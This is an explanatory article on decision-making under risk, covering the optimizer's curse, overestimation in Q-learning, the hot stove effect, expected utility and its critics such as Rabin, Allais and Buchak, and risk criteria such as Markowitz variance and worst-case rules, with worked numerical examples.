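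The correction can change which option ranks first. Suppose similar projects are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A familiar project has an estimate of 120 with an error of 10, and a novel one has an estimate of 140 with an error of 40. The corrected estimates are 116 and 108, so the company should prefer the familiar project. This may look like risk aversion, but the company is still maximising expected value, using the corrected estimates.

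The correction makes exceptional options look worse than they are. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which true values have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the error in a single observation also has a variance of 1, so the correction halves the observed value. An option worth 5 then has an average corrected estimate of 2.5. This error is acceptable because options worth 5 are extremely rare under these assumptions, and without the correction most observations that high would mislead the learner.

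Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. As one alternative, he suggests setting a minimum acceptable result and choosing the option whose result could fall furthest below its estimate, measured in units of that estimate's error, and still meet the minimum. If the company needs at least 100, the familiar project can fall short by two units and the novel one by only one. If it needs 130, only the novel project has a high enough estimate. This rule avoids assumptions about *m* and *τ*, but it replaces the expected-value criterion, and somebody still has to choose the minimum.

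Companies that run many experiments can estimate the missing distribution from their past results. Mudd et al. (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that a correction of this type reduced bias and gave more reliable margins of error than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta. It did so even when some of its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

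### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning is a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the discounted return an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. After receiving a reward *r* and arriving in a new state *s*′, the agent moves this estimate towards

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the new state. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates produces the optimizer's curse. The error then feeds into the estimate for the previous state, so it can build up over many updates.

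Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* describes a roulette test in which an agent can bet a dollar in 170 ways or walk away with nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the agent should walk away. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning with a common schedule for update sizes valued each bet at more than 22 dollars. A schedule that gives recent results more weight reduced this to about 9.60 dollars, which is still far too high.

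Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates, *A* and *B*, and uses each new experience to update only one of them, picked at random. When the agent updates *A*, it uses *A* to pick the best next action but takes the value of that action from *B*. The lucky results that made an action look too good in *A* don't affect its value in *B*, which comes from different experiences. In the roulette test, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

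Double Q-learning can instead underestimate values. If the action with the highest value under *A* is not the best one, *B*'s estimate is unbiased for that action but too low, on average, for the best action. In a small maze with random rewards of −12 or +10 per step, double Q-learning's estimate for the starting position was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's after 10,000 steps, but its policy earned much more. An agent can choose well despite inaccurate estimates if it ranks the actions correctly.

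The problem also occurs in neural networks that learn to play video games. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found that DQN, an algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network, overestimated its returns in all 49 Atari games they tested. To reduce the overestimates, they used an older copy of the network to value the actions that the current network picked. This raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. However, DQN already played Pong perfectly despite a slight overestimate, and the change lowered the score at Centipede from 63% to 21%.

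In two games, DQN's scores dropped just as its estimates began to rise sharply, which suggests that the overestimates caused the drop. An older copy of the network does not provide an independent check on the estimates, because it shares many of the same errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes using the older copy as only a partial remedy.

### The hot stove effect

Overestimates tend to lead to further trials, which can correct them, but a learner that avoids an option after a few bad results has no chance to correct an underestimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They showed that it biases learning against risky or new options.

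Denrell calculates the bias for a learner who draws two results from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and if it is negative, only one more. After a first average of +1, the ten extra draws bring the expected overall average down to 1/6. After a first average of −1, the single extra draw brings it up only to −2/3. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative one. The simple average is biased even though the learners record every result accurately, because the number of results they draw depends on the early ones.

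Learners who use the Bayesian correction avoid this bias on average. However, Denrell shows that most of them still underestimate the option, while a minority overestimate it by enough to offset the underestimates.

A learner that is only trying to maximise its average reward can act as if it disliked risk. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied ε-greedy, a simple algorithm that usually picks the action with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. Offered a sure 0 or an even chance of +1 or −1, it ends up choosing the sure 0 almost always, provided the random choices become rarer over time but never stop. The two actions have the same expected value, so this preference doesn't reduce the learner's expected reward. But the same preference can persist for a while when the risky action is better.

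The 9,000-dollar bet is a more extreme example. Suppose a learner keeps playing as long as its average is above zero, the amount it would get by declining. It has a 59% chance of a loss in the first 900 plays, and such a loss would make it stop for good while behind, even though the bet is favourable and the learner is risk-neutral. Until it loses, the learner values the bet at 10 dollars, about ten times its expected value.

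Haupt and Narayanan propose two corrections that keep the aim of maximising the average. One gives more weight to results from actions the algorithm was unlikely to choose at the time. The other adds a bonus to the estimate of any action the algorithm has rarely tried. The bonus deliberately raises these estimates, but it shrinks as the algorithm gathers evidence, whereas Q-learning still overvalued the roulette bets after 100,000 rounds.

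Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias against risky options, but also makes learners more likely to stay with options that really are poor. If a single bad result can be fatal, a learner may reasonably avoid retrying options that seem bad, even if that means missing some good ones. Pessimistic learning algorithms build in this kind of caution.

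### Telling a bad estimate from a bad criterion

Giving the decision-maker the true odds can help show whether the estimate or the criterion is at fault, but a changed choice is not conclusive. A player who takes the 9,000-dollar bet because they have never seen a loss may refuse it once they know the odds, but so may a player who doesn't care only about the average. In Hertwig and colleagues' first problem, students who read the odds were much less likely to choose the gamble with the higher expected value than those who had to sample. Better information made their choices worse by the expected-value criterion, because they had other reasons to prefer the sure 3 points.

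A recent experiment suggests that people may avoid rare prizes for reasons that have little to do with estimates. In *When jackpot misleads*, He, Rich and colleagues (2025) had 32 participants choose repeatedly between two options, in 14 blocks of 50 trials. In the blocks they analysed, one option paid 36 points on average and the other 27. Jackpot options paid 360 or 270 points in 10% of trials and otherwise nothing, while the others paid moderate amounts most or all of the time. After each choice, participants saw what both options had paid. They therefore saw jackpots even on options they had avoided, so the hot stove effect could not explain their choices.

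Participants chose the jackpot options less than half the time, and about equally often whether those options were the better or the worse choice. They made more mistakes when the worse option paid in jackpots, although merely undervaluing rare prizes should have made that option easy to reject. Chance may explain part of this pattern, because the better jackpot option can be expected to pay fewer than 27 points per trial in about a quarter of 50-trial blocks. But models with a fixed tendency towards or away from jackpots, regardless of their average value, fitted the choices better than models based on value alone. If participants had such a tendency, more accurate estimates would have changed these choices very little.

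Rats seem to treat extreme losses and extreme gains differently. In one experiment, 20 rats each spent 41 sessions choosing among four ports that gave them sugar pellets or made them wait. Fewer than 1% of outcomes were extreme, either 80 pellets or a wait of 240 seconds. Thirteen rats almost completely avoided the ports that could impose the long wait, even though this made their frequent losses larger, but they sought the 80 pellets only part of the time. Avoidance also increased just after a long wait.

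The two results do not conflict, because these rats had thousands of trials in which to learn, whereas the students in Hertwig and colleagues' study typically stopped after 15 draws. The rats' choices do not prove that they disliked risk, because the waits were long enough that avoiding them made sense once an animal took them into account. But a standard Q-learning model, which averages rare and common outcomes together, could not reproduce the difference between the rats' responses to extreme losses and extreme gains. A model that weighted extreme outcomes separately fitted much better, which suggests that the rats were doing something other than estimating an average.

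## Expected utility and its critics

A person who knows the exact odds of the 9,000-dollar bet and still refuses it has not miscalculated the average. The standard defence of averaging is that this person is averaging utility, not dollars, and that the classic cases are evidence only against averaging dollars. Daniel Bernoulli averaged utility in 1738, but he assumed that people should do so and did not argue for it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave an argument in 1944.

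### Four axioms and a theorem

Their argument starts from four conditions on a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them in roughly this form, where *A*, *B* and *C* are any gambles:

- *Completeness*: the person prefers *A* to *B*, prefers *B* to *A*, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
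- *Continuity*: if *B* lies between *A* and *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
- *Independence*: if *A* is at least as good as *B*, then a chance of *A* and otherwise *C* is at least as good as the same chance of *B* and otherwise *C*. The reverse also holds.

The theorem is that if someone's preferences satisfy all four conditions, one can give each outcome a utility such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

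The proof is easiest to follow when there is a best and a worst outcome. Continuity implies that every outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the intermediate outcome's utility. Independence implies that replacing each outcome of a gamble with the equivalent gamble between best and worst makes the original gamble no better or worse. Only the best and worst outcomes are then left, and the total chance of the best one is Σ *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ, the gamble's expected utility. The person prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so they rank gambles by expected utility. The argument doesn't assume the gamble is repeated, so it applies to a bet that someone will face only once.

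Expected utility theory also leaves people free to be as cautious as they like. If a player owns 10,000 dollars, the 9,000-dollar bet can leave them with 10,010 or 1,000 dollars. If these outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0, the utility of keeping 10,000 dollars is the smallest chance of 10,010 that the player would accept in exchange, with 1,000 dollars as the alternative. The bet offers a chance of 0.999. A player who insists on 0.9995 refuses it and a player content with 0.998 accepts. Both can satisfy the axioms, which restrict how a person's choices fit together rather than what the person chooses in a single case. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) makes the same point about saving lives. It argues that the standard axioms allow any degree of risk aversion, because they require only that people maximise the expected value of *some* increasing function of the number saved.

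Philosophers have questioned each of the axioms. Someone may be unable to rank a career in the army against one in the priesthood without being indifferent between them, which would violate completeness. Thalos (2017), in *Expectational v. Instrumental Reasoning*, objects that, under continuity, there is nothing a person can refuse to risk. If death is one of the outcomes, there must be some chance of death small enough to accept for a few dollars. A defender can reply that people do accept such chances, for instance when they drive across town to save money on groceries. Independence has attracted the most criticism, including the Allais problem discussed below.

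### The repair at work

With logarithmic utility, the 9,000-dollar bet changes the expected utility of a player who owns 10,000 dollars by

0.999 × ln(10,010/10,000) + 0.001 × ln(1,000/10,000) = 0.000999 − 0.002303 = −0.001304.

The player refuses, and would pay up to 13 dollars to get out of the bet. For a player who owns 100,000 dollars, the same calculation gives

0.999 × ln(100,010/100,000) + 0.001 × ln(91,000/100,000) = 0.0000999 − 0.0000943 = +0.0000056.

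This player accepts, although the bet is worth only about 56 cents to them instead of 99.

That fits what each player can afford to lose. But many people with far more than $100,000 would probably refuse the bet too, and diminishing utility doesn't explain their refusal nearly as well.

### Rabin's theorem

Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, describes a theorem about people who maximise expected utility and have a concave utility function, meaning that each extra dollar is worth no more to them than the one before. If such a person would refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110, whatever their wealth, then they must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any sum, however large.

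To see why, measure utility so that the 100 dollars just below the person's present wealth are worth 1 unit.

1. Because the person refuses the bet, the next 110 dollars are worth at most as much as those 100, so at most 1 unit.
2. If the person were 110 dollars richer, they would refuse again. The following 110 dollars are therefore worth at most as much as the 100 dollars just below that new level. Those 100 are the least valuable part of the 110 dollars in step 1, so they are worth at most 10/11 of a unit.
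3. By the same reasoning, each further block of 110 dollars is worth at most 10/11 of the block before it. The sum 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … is 11, so even an infinite gain is worth no more than 11 units.
4. Going down from present wealth, each block of 110 dollars is worth at least 1.1 times the block above it, and the first is worth at least 1.1 units. The first eight blocks, or 880 dollars, are therefore worth at least 12.6 units.

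Someone who always refuses to risk 10 dollars to win 11 must value a dollar at most 1/2,000 as much once they are 880 dollars richer. This small reluctance has such a large effect because the same utility function has to explain it at every level of wealth, so the reductions in the value of a dollar compound. Losing 880 dollars is therefore worse than any gain is good, and losing 1,000 is worse still.

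The theorem applies even if the person refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. Rabin calculates that someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $125 whenever they own less than $100,000 would, with $90,000, also turn down an even chance of losing $600 or gaining $36 billion.

Utility functions that imply sensible choices about large sums therefore make people almost risk-neutral about small ones. With logarithmic utility, anyone who owns more than 1,100 dollars accepts the bet of 100 against 110. Diminishing utility can still explain why people insure their houses and why the player with 10,000 dollars refuses the 9,000-dollar bet. But it doesn't explain well why a millionaire would refuse the same bet. With a utility function of the form −1/*w*ᵏ, where *w* is wealth and a higher *k* means more caution, *k* would have to be about 22. A millionaire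 that cautious would also refuse an even chance of losing 32,000 dollars, however large the possible gain.

### Losses, and bets in isolation

Rabin's explanation is loss aversion, a central part of prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the theory in 1979 as a description of how people choose, not as advice. In it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. They also replace probabilities with decision weights, which tend to exaggerate small probabilities.

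Leaving decision weights aside, a person who counts each lost dollar as 2.5 gained dollars values the 9,000-dollar bet at 9.99 − 2.5 × 9 = −12.51 (in thousands of dollars), whether they own 10,000 dollars or 10 million. They refuse to risk 100 dollars for an even chance of 110, but will risk 1,000 for an even chance of anything over 2,500. Caution about small bets no longer leads to absurd caution about large ones, because they judge each bet from a new reference point.

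How strongly people weigh losses seems to depend on how the experimenter puts the question. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, compare two earlier studies of an even chance of winning 2,000 dollars or losing 500. 45% accepted the gamble when asked whether to play, but 78% took it when asked to choose between it and "$0 with certainty". Ert and Erev then ran their own experiment, in which 150 students could win or lose real money. Among students who saw the stake as 1,000 agorot, 32% agreed to play, while 49% chose the gamble over a certain zero. Among those who saw it as 10 shekels, the same amount, the figures were 53% and 52%. A fixed distaste for losses probably wouldn't disappear when the unit changed. But the stakes were only about 2.70 dollars, and in a further experiment Ert and Erev found loss aversion when the stakes were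 high.

An economist could instead keep expected utility but apply it to income from the bet rather than to total wealth. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, attributes this reply to Cox and Sadiraj. It avoids Rabin's conclusion because the utility function no longer has to cover every level of wealth. But two people who end up with the same wealth can then value it differently because one gained money and the other lost some. This is much like the reference point in prospect theory.

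Another possibility is that people judge each bet as if it were their only risk. Most people's future wealth is already uncertain because of their jobs, houses and pensions. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) proves that for any favourable bet with limited payoffs, enough background risk of a suitable kind makes accepting the bet better than rejecting it by a very weak standard, first-order stochastic dominance. By this standard, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of ending up with any given amount or more, and a higher chance for some amounts.

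The same is true of the 9,000-dollar bet. Suppose the rest of a player's wealth is independent of the bet and follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak and long tails. If its standard deviation is at least 63,000 dollars, then for any given amount, accepting the bet raises the player's chance of ending up with more. Any theory that respects dominance then favours accepting, provided the player takes the other risks into account. A person with no house and a steady job may have too little background risk for this, but many millionaires have more than enough. People evidently don't reason this way. Among clients of one bank, whose median wealth was over 10 million dollars, 71% rejected a hypothetical bet with an even chance of winning 550 dollars or losing 500.

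One can also doubt that anyone really has the preferences Rabin starts from. *Risk aversion does not explain people’s betting behaviours*, a post on LessWrong, describes a similar case in which a man with 15,000 dollars refuses to risk 50 for an even chance of winning 55. Some readers replied that they would refuse such an offer only because a stranger who makes it probably knows something about the coin. Another thought a decision analyst should talk a client out of that preference rather than build a utility function around it. If that reader is right, the theorem shows that the refusal is a mistake and does not undermine expected utility as a guide to what people should do.

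### The Allais paradox

The economist Maurice Allais published a more direct challenge in 1953. In one version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *B* | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| *C* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *D* | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Most people prefer *A* to *B*, since *A* makes them millionaires for certain. Most also prefer *D* to *C*, because a 10% chance of 5 million seems better than an 11% chance of 1 million. No utility function allows both choices. Preferring *A* to *B* requires

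*u*(1) > 0.01*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1), or 0.11*u*(1) > 0.01*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(5).

Preferring *D* to *C* requires

0.90*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(5) > 0.11*u*(1) + 0.89*u*(0), or 0.01*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(5) > 0.11*u*(1).

These contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so this has nothing to do with how quickly money loses its value.

The axiom at fault is independence. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under *A* as under *B*, and the same under *C* as under *D*, so if one of them comes up, the choice makes no difference. If one of the other eleven comes up, the choice in both pairs is between 1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of 5 million. In *Choice Under Uncertainty*, Machina (1990) presents the usual argument for independence as a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the choice won't have mattered, and if it lands heads, the person faces the original choice and should decide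 as they would have without the coin. Savage's version of the axiom, for choices without stated odds, is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same result in some circumstances, that result should not affect which of them a person prefers.

Savage made the common choices when he first saw the problem, then decided on reflection that they were a mistake. One argument for his view is that the same ticket separates 99% from 100% and 10% from 11%, yet the step to certainty feels much larger. But his change of mind was not typical. Machina reports three experiments, published between 1968 and 1974, in which people faced problems of this kind and then read arguments for and against the expected-utility answer. None found that people mostly moved towards that answer, though people can persist in a mistake after hearing it explained.

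The other reading is that the choices are reasonable. With *A* and *B*, a person who draws one of the first eleven tickets has just missed a million dollars that was almost certain, and may not want to take more risk. With *C* and *D*, the same tickets are an unexpected piece of luck, so the person has less to protect. In general, according to Machina, the better off people would be if a coin landed tails, the less risk they want to bear if it lands heads.

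In Hertwig and colleagues' study, most of the students who read the odds took 3 points for certain over an 80% chance of 4, but most also preferred a 20% chance of 4 to a 25% chance of 3. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, which should not change anyone's preference under expected utility. Machina describes many experiments with the same result.

A defender of expected utility can accept the common Allais choices by describing the outcomes more fully. Someone who draws ticket 1 under *B* gets nothing and also regrets having given up a certain million. If that is worse than getting nothing without the regret, the two inequalities no longer share a *u*(0) term, so they don't contradict each other.

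### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak accepts the Allais choices without redescribing the outcomes. In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (Buchak 2012), she objects that expected utility leaves no room for caring about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to an even chance of two or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting one. Expected utility can represent both drinkers' preferences only with a utility function in which the second cup is worth less than the first, although that is true of only one of them.

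Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a *risk function*, *r*. For a gamble with a worse outcome of utility *u*₁ and a better one of utility *u*₂, which has probability *p*, the value is

*u*₁ + *r*(*p*)(*u*₂ − *u*₁).

The person is sure of at least *u*₁, and *r*(*p*) is the weight they give to the chance of doing better. The function *r* never falls as *p* rises, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the person gives less weight to uncertain improvements.

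Suppose a player with *r*(*p*) = *p*² values every dollar equally. The 9,000-dollar bet is then worth

−9,000 + 0.999² × 9,010 = −9,000 + 8,991.99 = −8.01 dollars,

so the player refuses at any level of wealth. They also refuse to risk 100 dollars for an even chance of 110, but will risk 1,000 for anything over 3,000. The caution comes from *r*, so the utility of money doesn't have to collapse as the player gets richer.

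With more than two outcomes, the method starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting at least that better outcome. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) shows that ordinary expected utility can take the same form, with the probabilities themselves as the weights. For the Allais gambles, let *r*(*p*) = *p*² and suppose that winning nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

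| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1 | 1 |
| *B* | 0.89 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| *C* | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| *D* | 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.0200 |

A person who maximises expected utility chooses *B* and *D*. The risk-weighted calculation favours *A* and *D*, as most people do.

### Objections and replies

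Anyone who chooses *A* and *D* violates the sure-thing principle, and the principle's supporters consider that enough to reject Buchak's theory. Buchak replies that the principle assumes what is in dispute. The prizes on tickets 12 to 100 make no difference when the gambles are compared ticket by ticket, but they do determine whether a gamble guarantees a million dollars. She keeps a weaker form of the principle, which applies only when the possible events fall in the same order, from worst to best, under each gamble. Rachael Briggs objects that people who give up the full principle can no longer simplify decisions by ignoring what the options have in common. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, a reply to Briggs and Richard Pettigrew, Buchak maintains that people who follow her theory are rational, though she grants that it has some drawbacks.

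The most widely discussed objection concerns choices made in stages. Suppose the person in the Allais example chooses *A* over *B*, then learns that the ticket is one of the first eleven and may switch. The choice is now between 1 million for certain, worth 1, and a 10-in-11 chance of 5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, so the person switches. But a plan to switch in that event is the same as gamble *B*, which they ranked below *A* at the start. They should therefore want to prevent themselves from switching, or to refuse free and accurate information about the ticket until the choice is final. A person who maximises expected utility never has this problem, because independence makes the later choice agree with the original plan.

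Defenders of such theories can answer that a person may judge a plan as a whole and then stick to it. Someone who chose *A* for its guarantee has a reason not to give up that guarantee halfway through. But it is difficult to explain why a plan should still bind a person who now prefers something else and would lose nothing but the plan by changing course. Alternatively, the person can predict the switch and make arrangements for it in advance, giving something up to do so. Buchak accepts that it can be rational to decline free information, since information can also lead a person to a choice that turns out badly. Her critics regard that as a serious defect in a theory of rational choice. In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), Buchak also answers James Joyce on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss.

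It is unclear whether Buchak's theory accounts for the Allais choices in real life. Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue in *No escape from Allais* that the theory applies only when the outcomes cover everything the person cares about. Winning nothing is not such an outcome, because the rest of the person's life can still go well or badly. They say the theory struggles to produce the usual choices once the calculation includes these further uncertainties. Buchak has offered two replies, and they find fault with both.

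Similarly, the millionaire with *r*(*p*) = *p*² refuses the 9,000-dollar bet only by treating it in isolation from background risk, since the risk-weighted rule also respects dominance. More generally, Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's apply to theories other than expected utility. Replacing expected utility therefore does not by itself justify caution about small stakes.

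### Outcomes or the rule

In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) argues that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. If a millionaire refuses the 9,000-dollar bet, a defender of expected utility can say that losing 9,000 dollars by gambling is worse for them than losing it in some other way. Buchak can say instead that the millionaire gives more weight to bad outcomes, even though gambling doesn't make the loss itself any worse. In her *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), she treats attitudes to risk as a third component of rational choice, separate from utilities and probabilities.

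One can try to separate the two accounts by removing the feelings. Suppose an accountant settles the bet and the millionaire never learns the result. If the reason for refusing was fear of regret, the millionaire should now accept. A millionaire who still refuses seems to dislike the gamble itself. But a defender of expected utility can count having taken the risk as part of the outcome, even if nobody feels anything about it.

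If that defence allows any difference between two gambles to count as a difference between their outcomes, no pattern of choices violates the axioms, so a person cannot fail to follow expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a second worry, that people would need preferences about impossible outcomes. Applying the axioms to the Allais problem, for instance, may require asking how the person ranks getting nothing *for certain*, accompanied by regret at having passed up a certain million. Defenders therefore need a rule for which differences count, and they do not agree on one. Buchak avoids that difficulty because her theory can leave the outcomes as they are, but she has to defend a person who pays not to be told which ticket came up.

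## Criteria that take account of risk

Engineers, investors and regulators often use rules that score a gamble directly from its payoffs and probabilities, without first settling what counts as an outcome, and choose the option with the highest score. These rules lead to different choices about the 9,000-dollar bet, and each leads to a bad choice in some other case. The scores below count gains as positive, and declining the bet scores zero unless stated otherwise. Many finance texts score losses instead, which reverses the signs.

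### Likely outcomes and targets

Textbooks on operations research (the mathematical study of planning and management), such as Hamdy Taha's, list several alternatives to expected value. The simplest is to plan for the most likely outcome and ignore the rest. The 9,000-dollar bet will most likely pay 10 dollars, so a player who follows this rule takes it, and would still take it if the loss were 9 million dollars.

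Lecture notes on decision theory from Tamkang University warn against this rule when there are many possible outcomes with small probabilities, or when several outcomes tie as the most likely. The answer can also depend on how the player describes the outcomes. Suppose the winner receives a ten-dollar note with one of 1,000 equally likely serial numbers. If the player counts each serial number as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 0.000999, and the loss, at 0.001, becomes the most likely outcome.

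Under the aspiration-level criterion, a player chooses the option most likely to reach a target. A player who aims not to lose money declines the bet, because declining is certain to meet that target and the bet has only a 99.9% chance of doing so. A player who aims to gain at least 5 dollars accepts the bet, because declining cannot meet that target.

Managers may find targets useful when they can't put a price on every outcome. In one of the Tamkang examples, demand lies between 10 and 20 units, with lower amounts more likely. The seller wants an average shortage of at most 2 units and an average surplus of at most 4. Any stock from 13 to 17 units meets both targets. The seller can find this range without deciding what a disappointed customer costs, but still has to choose one of the five quantities.

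The weakness of a target is that all failures count the same, however large the loss. Of the five bets described earlier with an expected value of 99 cents, a player who wants to gain at least 5 dollars should, by this criterion, choose the one that risks 900,990 dollars, because it fails least often.

### Markowitz and the variance

A more common approach is to subtract a penalty for spread from the expected value. If *K* is a number that expresses how much the decision-maker dislikes variance, the score of a gamble *X* is

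E[*X*] − *K* Var(*X*).

The variance of the 9,000-dollar bet is about 81,100, so a player with *K* = 0.000013 gives it a score of 0.99 − 1.05 = −0.06 and declines. A player with *K* below about 0.0000122 accepts.

The economist Harry Markowitz made variance the standard measure of risk in finance. He recalls in his Nobel autobiography, *Harry M. Markowitz*, that he got the idea while reading John Burr Williams's *Theory of Investment Value*. Williams valued a share by its future dividends. Since nobody knows those dividends in advance, Markowitz took him to mean their expected value. But an investor who cares only about expected value should put everything into the share with the highest expected value, and Markowitz knew that investors did not do this and should not.

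Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, concluded that the rule of maximising expected return "must be rejected", both as a description of investors and as advice to them. He argued that spreading money over all the shares that tie for the highest expected return does not rescue the rule, because share prices move together too much for the law of large numbers to remove the risk. In his example, a portfolio of sixty railway companies is less diversified than one of the same size that includes mines, utilities and manufacturers.

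Suppose each share's annual return has a standard deviation of 20%. A portfolio split equally among sixty shares has a standard deviation of 2.6% if their returns are independent, but 14.3% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, adding more such shares cannot reduce the standard deviation below 14.1%.

Markowitz called a portfolio efficient if no other offers a higher expected return without more variance, or less variance without a lower expected return. He left the choice among efficient portfolios to the investor. Setting a value of *K* is one way to make that choice.

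*K* is easy to choose badly because variance is in squared dollars. The Tamkang notes give an example with figures that fit a factory with 50 machines, each costing 10 dollars to service and 100 dollars to repair after a breakdown. Servicing them all every third period has the lowest expected cost, at 367 dollars a period. With *K* = 1, the criterion instead favours servicing them every period, at a guaranteed cost of 500 dollars, because the variance of the cheaper plan is about 6,256. But if costs are in thousands of dollars and *K* is still 1, the cheaper plan's expected cost becomes 0.367 and its variance 0.006, so the criterion favours it again.

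Variance also counts unexpectedly good outcomes as risk. A free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100,000 dollars has an expected value of 1,000 dollars and a variance of 99 million. A player with *K* = 0.000013 gives it a score of −287 and refuses it, although they cannot lose money by accepting it. With the same chance of winning, the player would accept a ticket with a prize of 40,000 dollars but refuse one with a prize above about 77,700 dollars.

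Variance also does not show whether the rare outcome is a gain or a loss. A ticket that costs 8.02 dollars and has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaving the buyer 9,001.98 dollars ahead has exactly the same mean and variance as the 9,000-dollar bet. The two gambles therefore get the same score for every value of *K*. Markowitz suggested that a propensity to gamble might be connected with the third moment of the returns, which measures their asymmetry. He recommended his rule more for investment than for speculation.

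### The worst case

Under the worst-case criterion, the bet scores −9,000, so the player declines it. The player must also decline any other venture with a possible loss, however unlikely. García and Fernández report the view that the criterion is too restrictive because it gives full weight to severe events that may never happen.

The criterion can also fail to give an answer. If the player might die in an accident on the way home whether or not they take the bet, both options have the same worst outcome. In practice, people who use the criterion ignore such possibilities, so they must judge which outcomes are too unlikely to matter.

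The Hurwicz criterion, a milder version of the worst-case criterion, scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, with a fixed weight on the best. In the Tamkang notes, the owner of some premises can open a luxury clothes shop, which earns 100,000 dollars in a boom and loses 30,000 in a slump. An ordinary clothes shop would earn 50,000 in a boom or 15,000 in a slump, and renting out the premises brings in 20,000 either way. Under the worst-case criterion, the owner rents out the premises. With a weight of 0.2 on the best outcome, the luxury shop scores −4,000, the ordinary shop 22,000 and renting 20,000, so the owner opens the ordinary shop. The Hurwicz criterion does not use probabilities, so a player would need a weight above 0.9989 to accept the 9,000-dollar bet whether the chance of loss were one half or one in a billion.

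One can also apply worst-case reasoning to the probabilities instead of the outcomes. García and Fernández describe a version for decision-makers who know only that the true probabilities lie within some set. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under the least favourable probabilities in the set and chooses the option with the highest result. If the chance of losing the 9,000-dollar bet is between 0.0009 and 0.0011, the lowest expected value is +0.09 dollars and the player accepts. If the chance could be as high as 0.0015, the lowest is −3.52 dollars and the player declines. This version is much less extreme than considering only the worst outcome, but somebody has to decide how wide the range of probabilities should be.

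### Exponential utility and risk tolerance

Decision analysts often use the exponential utility function −e^(−*x*/*T*), where *x* is the gain in dollars and *T* is the person's *risk tolerance*, also in dollars. The larger *T* is, the less risk-averse the person. The certainty equivalent of a gamble *X* is then

−*T* ln E[e^(−*X*/*T*)],

which is also known as the entropic risk measure. For the 9,000-dollar bet it is about −4.6 dollars when *T* is 10,000 and +0.57 dollars when *T* is 100,000. A player with a risk tolerance of about 44,000 dollars is indifferent.

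When *T* is large compared with the stakes, the certainty equivalent is close to E[*X*] − Var(*X*)/(2*T*), so the criterion behaves like a variance penalty with *K* = 1/(2*T*). García and Fernández treat both approaches as equating risk with variance. That is only roughly true for the 9,000-dollar bet. At *T* = 10,000, the variance formula gives −3.06 dollars instead of −4.6, because it leaves out the extra weight that the exponential function gives to a large loss. Exponential utility also rises with every extra dollar, so anyone who uses it would accept a free lottery ticket.

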